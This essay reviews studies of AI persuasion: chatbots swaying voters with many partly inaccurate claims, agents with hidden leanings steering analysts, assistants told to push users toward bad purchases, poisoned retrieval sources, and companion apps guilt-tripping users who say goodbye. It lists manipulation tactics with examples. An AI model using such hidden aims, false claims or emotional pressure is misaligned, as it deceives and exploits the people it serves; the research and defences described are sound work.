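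The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Conversations of this kind contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Someone talking to the most persuasive system would therefore hear roughly 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones. This is about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones as the average across all conditions (4.7 and 0.9).

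The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, models make false claims because they run out of solid facts when told to produce many.

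### Voters in three countries

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Among 27 tactics, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, and talking about policy worked better than talking about personality.

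The effects were larger when the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters' preferences often moved by 10 percentage points or more across the studies. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of more than 10 points, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

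Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, because someone can move three points on a scale and still vote the same way. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). An AI can therefore persuade people without hiding that it is trying to, just as Janice's father could openly make her feel guilty. But people who have agreed to listen to an argument may do so more patiently than they would at home.

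### Tailoring the message to the person

Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, many people have worried about messages that exploit an individual's psychology. The evidence that such tailoring works is mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024) and found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found a similar advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality (*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 2024), though they measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were.

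Other researchers found little or no benefit from tailoring messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some conditions also details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point.

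These findings may be compatible, because the researchers tailored different things. Tailoring a message to an anxious reader is different from tailoring it to a forty-year-old Labour voter. Tailoring may also matter less in a conversation, because Ruth tells the chatbot her objection and it can respond without a profile. The tests also gave the models only basic information about people they had never talked to. An assistant that Ruth has talked to for a year about her brother, debts and insomnia would have far more information about her, and these experiments don't show how persuasive it could be.

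### Against debaters and fundraisers

If people are persuaded largely by facts, a computer should have an advantage over any human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, registering their plans before collecting the data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the four experiments were about British policy. The best human persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except the random crowd workers, who could earn a £10 bonus.

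| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

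The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned to make 54% more checkable claims but became only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

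The researchers then limited the AI's speed and message length. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When held to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. The AI therefore seems to have won by making more points in the time available, rather than by being a subtler judge of people.

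The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. A person who waits a minute and a half for a reply also has time to think of objections. The human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited, which would have handicapped anyone with good notes. The AI's lead is therefore partly due to people having to write every sentence from scratch.

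In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. But it is easier to give away an unexpected pound than to set up a monthly payment, and the canvassers might do better on a doorstep than in a chat window.

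### From opinion to signature

The techniques that change opinions may not be the ones that get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested this with real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments. After a conversation with an AI, participants could sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear war or the treatment of mother pigs, using their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

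The second experiment compared eight strategies. One model gave facts about the issue, another asked people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and another led them from small agreements to larger ones. Others appealed to emotion or asked people to imagine regretting that they hadn't signed. The factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

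The researchers found no correlation across conditions between changing opinions and getting signatures. But the first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second only eight strategies, and the strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so a real connection would have been hard to detect. A more informative result is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did.

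The conversations therefore often got people to act on views they already held. That seems less threatening to autonomy than giving them new views, but it depends on how the model does it. Helping a willing signer find a spare minute is harmless enough. Leading someone through a series of small agreements works partly because people dislike seeming inconsistent, which is not a reason to sign. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

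### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Counting changed minds or signatures doesn't show whether a model used good arguments or tricks. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much its influence changes people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). The experiment with Ruth's two funds was one part of their work, which also covered public policy and health. In total, 10,101 people in the same three countries took part, and the model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

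In the policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to an invented campaign group. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements. For sleep, one worked quickly but could leave people groggy, while the other was slower and gentler. As in the savings experiment, people talked to a model told to manipulate, talked to one without that instruction, or read slanted cards.

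The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means turning people against some other group
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model counted the manipulative tactics, after the researchers had compared its judgements with those of human raters. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. Overall, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instruction to manipulate and 8.8% without it. These rates cover only the policy conversations, not those about money or health.

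| Subject | Compared with the cards | Effect of the instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures, but not clearly more donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both models changed more beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing beliefs, but reversed no more |
| Health | Only the model told to manipulate reversed more beliefs, and neither clearly changed behaviour | Reversed more beliefs |

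In health, the model without the instruction strengthened people's existing beliefs less than the cards did. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually effective in health. The researchers had presented them as reviews from a focus group, and people may trust other patients more than financial analysts. Because the model was compared with such effective cards, its weak result doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

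Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to doing something, including spending money. As with the petitions, the results for opinion and action didn't match. Results from Americans may therefore not apply in other countries. But the comparison combines the different conditions, and some of the materials varied by country, so it doesn't show that manipulation in particular works better in India.

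The study's main limitation is that its measure of efficacy counts any change of mind in the model's direction, whether fear or a correct account of the fees produced it. Comparing the two models gives some evidence about the effect of manipulation. In the policy conversations, one model used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other, yet the outcomes were about the same. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt changed fewer beliefs than others, while those with maligning or doubts about the person's environment changed more. But the model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting, in which case the fear didn't cause the failure.

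To isolate the effect of manipulation, the researchers would have needed another group who talked to a model that openly argued for the same fund using only sound reasons. The difference between that group and the manipulated one would show how much the manipulative tactics added. The study is still good evidence that a one-sided conversation can change people's minds, and it supports Shen and colleagues' finding that the number of tactics used is a poor predictor of how much people's minds change.

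### The sceptics' case

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade but argues that getting people's attention is harder, because few voters will spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign invited a million people to chat, 1% accepted, and 3% of those changed their vote, it would gain 300 votes. An advertisement that reached half a million people and changed one vote in a thousand would gain 500.

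Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly change the nature of politics.

The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers who had tested the debaters contacted their participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than others when the researchers offered them another pound. Lisa Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes the models as persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so,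 which fits these numbers.

The argument about attention is strong for a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot, but weaker for an assistant they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that gave its assistant an undisclosed leaning wouldn't need to attract their attention first.

A change of opinion that fades after a fortnight can still affect an election if it happens shortly before the vote, and a signature or donation still counts after the enthusiasm has gone. Daily conversations with an assistant might also renew the effect before it fades. Nobody in these experiments talked to a persuasive model regularly for months, so the results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would get used to them.

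Most of the experiments presented only one side. In a real campaign, Ruth would also hear from opponents, and she could ask a second chatbot what the first had left out. Both would protect her better against one campaign's chatbot than against a bias shared by all the popular assistants.

### When many claims stop being reasons

Rational persuasion requires reasons that a person can inspect and reject. Facts usually serve as those reasons, and they work better than moral reframing or personal profiles, but this is reassuring only if people have time to check them. In the debater experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. If Ruth needed two minutes to check each claim, she would need well over an hour to check them all.

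People can reasonably believe doctors and timetables without checking them, because they have some grounds for trust. But in those experiments, participants' trust didn't depend much on whether the claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up.

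Making more claims might persuade people in several ways. Each claim could add a little evidence, or a longer list could be more likely to include the point that matters to Ruth. Either would be compatible with good reasoning. But she might also take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a mistake if the persuader had chosen what to include.

Suppose 60% of the facts about a good fund are favourable, and 40% of the facts about a bad one. A fact picked at random is then 1.5 times as likely to be favourable if the fund is good. Ten favourable facts in a row, each picked at random, multiply the odds that the fund is good by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. If the adviser instead searched for ten favourable facts, it could have found them for either fund, so Ruth learns nothing from how many it found. Individual facts, such as a low fee, may still be useful to her.

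A list of true statements can mislead someone who doesn't know how the adviser chose them. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the model was arguing for one side and could allow for that. The people invited to sign petitions had less chance to do so, because the models had instructions to hide their purpose. False claims make the influence manipulative more directly under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because they misrepresent information.

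A developer whose system drafts a dozen replies and sends the one most likely to persuade Ruth is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if every sentence she reads happens to be true. The developer could also require the replies to be accurate and to mention the strongest point on the other side. That would probably make them less persuasive, and the size of the drop would be a fair measure of how far the original system had relied on what Ruth didn't know.

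## Steering people through advice with a hidden leaning

An AI assistant can influence a decision while seeming only to help with it, which is less visible than a chatbot arguing for nuclear power. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to compare pension funds. It proposes ranking them by their returns over the past five years, which happens to favour risky funds. It then drafts the comparison, leaves out a dull fund with low fees, and recommends the fund that ranked highest. Ruth approves each step and signs the form herself. She may remember the whole decision as her own, but the assistant may have determined the result when it chose how to rank the funds.

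### Fifty analysts and a coin

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, who use data to estimate what effect something had.

The fictional client, a farming cooperative called Greenfields, subsidised an advisory service that its members could choose to join. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and the service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and had to make four decisions before giving a recommendation. The data scientist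 Turner reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026).

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare farms directly and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The full membership |
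| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the answer. Suppose the service raised yields per hectare by 5% and costs by 4%. Yield per dollar would then rise by only about 1%. The service would pass the board's test on yield per hectare and fail it on yield per dollar, even though both calculations are correct.

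For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know it was favouring an option.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The researchers' main estimate is that people picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Unless some people deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, this means that about seven in ten decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

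The researchers also flipped a coin for the final recommendation, but the effect there was only 17 points and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Each person made just one recommendation, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 35 points. But the four earlier leanings predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, but the result makes sense, because once the figures show a gain of 1%, people need no further argument for ending the service.

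Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and 52% felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's opinions. People who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

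### How the agent got its way

The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77% of the decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

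Experience doesn't reliably protect people from anchors. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Those prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted it, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. In the Greenfields trial, neither experience, education nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, though 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

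The trial has other weaknesses. It used a single task with invented data, in a field that was new to the analysts, and nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone who knew farming, or who would have to face the farmers afterwards, might have resisted more. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, so they could in principle have adjusted it to what they had seen. Such an adjustment could hardly explain a 72-point effect, but the possibility is a reason for more caution about the smaller effects.

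Real agents have leanings. When the researchers gave the agent no instruction to favour an option, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A shared leaning could make separate teams agree for no good reason. Suppose ten teams study the same question, and each is equally likely to choose either of two measures. All ten will choose the same one about 0.2% of the time. If they all use an agent with the same leaning and follow it 86% of the time, all ten will choose the measure it favours about 22% of the time. A reader would naturally take their agreement as strong evidence, although one model produced much of that agreement.

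### Persuasion, deference or manipulation

Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The case for that is weaker than it looks, because the agent was told to be honest and the options it promoted were reasonable. Analysts who repeated its arguments without naming it weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. A student who learns a proof from a teacher will later give the proof, not the teacher, as the reason for believing the theorem. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

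Following the agent may also have been sensible, because an analyst who has watched it write good code for half an hour has some reason to listen to it. Another 11 analysts worked without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using the agent. The true benefit could be much smaller, since these 11 analysts chose to work without AI and the 55% represents only six analyses.

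That reason doesn't extend very far, though. An adviser's opinion is useful only if it depends on the question. A doctor's preference for one drug is useful because a different patient would have got a different recommendation. The agent's preference depended on a coin, so the analysts could learn nothing from it about which measure suited Greenfields. They weren't being foolish, because they couldn't have known this. They could still have judged the agent's arguments on their merits, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. The researchers trace the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

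The trial therefore fits neither description very well. The analysts presumably took the leaning for the agent's own assessment, and the researchers hid that it wasn't. The researchers are responsible for that deception, but it's a small part of what happened. If the agent had come to the same views through ordinary training, the conversations could have been identical, and most people would call them advice.

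If a fertiliser company had chosen the leanings to sell fertiliser, the conversations could again have been identical, but they would be manipulation on Klenk's account, since the company would have picked the arguments for their effect on sales. An analyst who searched the transcripts for guilt trips and false claims would find nothing wrong in any of the three versions. The versions differ in why the agent had its leaning, which the analyst can't learn from the conversation.

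### When the favoured option is worse

The Greenfields trial can't show whether a hidden leaning would lead people to choose something bad for them, because both options were defensible at every step. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index but charged different fees.

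Suppose provider A charges Ruth $1 for each monthly purchase and keeps 5% of the final sum, while provider B charges $5 a purchase and keeps 1%. If she invests $200 a month, A leaves her (200 − 1) × 0.95 = $189.05 of each payment, before any gains or losses, and B leaves her (200 − 5) × 0.99 = $193.05. Market gains or losses multiply both figures by the same factor, so B is better for her in every case. If she invested $50 a month, A would be better. The better provider can therefore be calculated from the amount she invests each month and doesn't depend on her taste.

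A random draw determined which provider the chatbot would promote. When it promoted the better one, the share of people who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people with no advice. When it promoted the worse one, the share was 29.3 points lower. Human advisers working for a commission also influenced people in both directions, but less. A chatbot presented as the bank's own shifted the share by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one.

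In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant instructed to steer users towards bad choices. They asked 233 people to imagine a situation, such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend, and to rate four options before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. One option was clearly the best. The others were bad in different ways, such as a cheap tracker with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Some people talked to a neutral assistant, and others to one whose instructions awarded it 100 points for moving the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one.

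The odds that someone would end up rating the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the manipulative assistant as with the neutral one for purchases, and 5.5 times as high for emotional problems. Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of people had preferred the promoted option after talking to the neutral assistant, odds 5.2 times as high would mean about 57% did with the manipulative one. That is still a large difference, although the situations were imaginary and nobody had to live with their choice.

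A third group talked to an assistant that also had a list of established psychological tactics. The researchers found no clear evidence that it did better overall than the assistant given only a hidden aim, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get much the same effect.

Shen and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary use. Their participants chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. Some of the assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments or getting the person to depend on AI. People who talked to one of these had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Ratings across the whole study changed by about 16 points out of 100 on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to assistants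 with no hidden aim. Some of the change is probably just people placing a slider differently the second time. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so they can't say whether the changes lasted.

An assistant can also mislead people through the documents it retrieves. *The Illusion of Choice* describes experiments in which researchers planted corrupted sources for a system that looked up documents before answering, and also told the system to slant how it presented them. In decisions with a known right answer, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents making the same decisions on someone's behalf fell by up to 28 points, so handing the choice to a second AI would have reduced the errors but not eliminated them.

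### Opinions in a draft

An AI writing assistant can influence people's opinions even when they haven't asked it for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. They were about twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph supporting that side. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also moved towards it. Most hadn't noticed that the assistant was biased.

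Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later confirmed the effect in two larger experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. The researchers also gave some people a plain list of similar points before they wrote. The list influenced people less than the suggestions did, so the information alone doesn't explain the effect. Writing a sentence probably makes the view in it feel more like one's own, even if someone else supplied half the sentence. Something similar may have happened in the choice blindness experiments, where people defended a face they hadn't chosen.

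This influence is hard to see partly because Ruth can easily reject any single suggestion. But she sees only the phrases the assistant offers, and when she is tired or in a hurry, accepting one takes less effort than thinking of another. An assistant that finishes her sentences in a hundred emails a week has many more chances to influence her than a campaign's chatbot does, although these experiments were too short to show whether the effects build up.

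### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have a motive to sell such influence. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2026 that persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, according to Greubel and colleagues' review of earlier work. Another team tested the models and found that commercial incentives could lead them to recommend more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest.

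So far, the companies say they keep advertising out of the answers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It said the ads would appear in labelled boxes below the answer, match the conversation, and stay away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also said advertisers would not see people's conversations or influence ChatGPT's answers. The following month Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no ads. It argued that if a user mentioned sleeping badly, an assistant without advertisers would explore the possible causes, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to consider whether there was something to sell.

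A labelled advertisement is much less worrying than a leaning in the answer, because Ruth can recognise the advertisement and skip it. OpenAI's promise about the answers is harder for her to check, since a recommendation influenced by an advertiser could read exactly like any other. An outside auditor could do better by asking the same questions many times before and after a brand starts advertising, and counting how often the assistant recommends that brand. An increase wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, since the brand might have improved its product or got more press, but it would be a reason to ask for an explanation.

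The promise also doesn't cover everything advertising could change. A company that earns more when people ask about products has a reason to keep versions of the model that steer conversations towards shopping, even if every recommendation is impartial. Ruth would then get honest answers but spend more of her time being sold things. OpenAI said it wouldn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which removes only one version of this incentive.

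### Why labels often fail

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, has not worked well in experiments with chatbots. Salvi and colleagues found that telling people a product was sponsored didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Greubel and colleagues found the same for a bank's chatbot when people knew the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers that the assistant was biased, either before or after they used it, and the warnings made no difference.

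Knowing that the bank has a financial interest doesn't tell Ruth how to treat its advice. The bank may earn money from good funds as well as bad ones, and in the experiment the promoted provider was sometimes the better one. Ignoring the bank's advice entirely would be a mistake if she had no other way of comparing the fees. Ideally she would disregard the recommendation and check the reasons given for it, but that means checking the fees, which is the difficult part she went to the chatbot to avoid.

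Disclosure can even make things worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and did worse than those who hadn't been told. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reviews other research which found that people can feel more pressure to follow advice once they distrust it. If Ruth knows that her adviser earns a commission, she may feel that turning down the fund would be accusing him of cheating her, though she is perhaps less likely to worry about offending a chatbot.

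### An interface that names the tactics

Smith and colleagues tried a much more specific warning. They built an interface called DISARM and tested it on 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. The chatbot might, for example, nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used a normal chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest message.

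From then on, a small tag marked each reply that contained a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the tag highlighted the manipulative words, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, showed what share of the replies contained such tactics. The researchers had first tried a permanent panel with a full list, but people in early interviews found it overwhelming and ignored it.

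People with the normal window moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. But both groups' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points. Talking the question over seems to have made people surer, whether or not they had been misled.

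DISARM may have worked where labels failed because it pointed to particular words while people were reading them. A "Sponsored" label leaves readers to work out what, if anything, is wrong with an answer. DISARM's warning was also much harsher, and people who have just been told that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report agreeing with it.

The experiment included only a manipulative chatbot, so it can't show whether such warnings would also make people reject good advice. A warning that makes Ruth distrust everything would produce the same 78%. The researchers would need to add false warnings to an honest chatbot and see how many people rejected its advice. Trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end, after the researchers revealed the deception.

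A bigger practical problem is that the interface identified the chatbot's tactics from a plan the chatbot had to write before each reply, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users wouldn't publish those plans. The researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text instead, but gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs little better than chance. So the 78% shows what is possible with perfect information about the tactics, which no product can yet offer for a chatbot whose maker won't cooperate.

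The participants' messages suggest that people need a lot of help to resist a chatbot's hidden leaning. In the conversations with warnings, about 40% of messages showed no resistance, although this includes messages sent before the first warning. Participants disputed what the chatbot told them in 28% of messages, asked for the other side of the argument in 5.5%, questioned its motives in fewer than 5%, and demanded sources in only 1%. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but that doesn't prove that resisting protects anyone, since people who already agreed with the chatbot had little reason to resist.

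### Hearing the other side

In the Greenfields trial, the agent made honest arguments and used no obvious tricks, so DISARM would have had little to flag. It could have revealed only that the agent had instructions to favour an option, and an agent whose leaning came from training might have no such instructions.

Changing what the assistant offers may help more with leanings of this kind. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, a table of how much money the person would end up with under each provider, given the amount they were investing, would have shown which provider was worse, whatever the chatbot recommended. No calculation can settle whether to measure yield by the hectare or by the dollar. For choices like this, the researchers suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own, according to IT之家. Turner recommends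 standing instructions that make the agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

The trial didn't test these remedies, but it gives some idea of how well asking first might work. Among analysts who had already taken a side when the agent argued against it, 60% switched, which was 53 percentage points more than among those whose agent agreed with them. Forming an opinion first therefore probably helps a little, but most of the analysts who heard a good argument against their opinion gave it up, in many cases without hearing anything more in its favour.

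## Emotional attachment and handing over judgement

The analysts in the Greenfields trial had only just started using the agent they followed. Other people talk to chatbots about their marriages and fears, sometimes every day for months. Over time they can become attached to the chatbot, so that leaving it hurts, and begin to let it make decisions for them. Either can happen without the other, but a person who is attached to a chatbot may find it harder to question its advice.

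People often become attached to an AI without intending to. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who first used AI for tasks like working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude, which she calls Theodore, declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. Her route seems to be common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of that group had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and few had used companion apps.

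### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers usually gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that some users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a friend. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half in some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives the app a chance to respond just before the user leaves.

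To see how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular ones. It chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app and coded the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31.0%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

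| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." |
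| Restraining the user in words | 13.4% | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | The chatbot carries on talking |

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Participants then had to send a goodbye message, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. When Jessie wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other tactics kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds.

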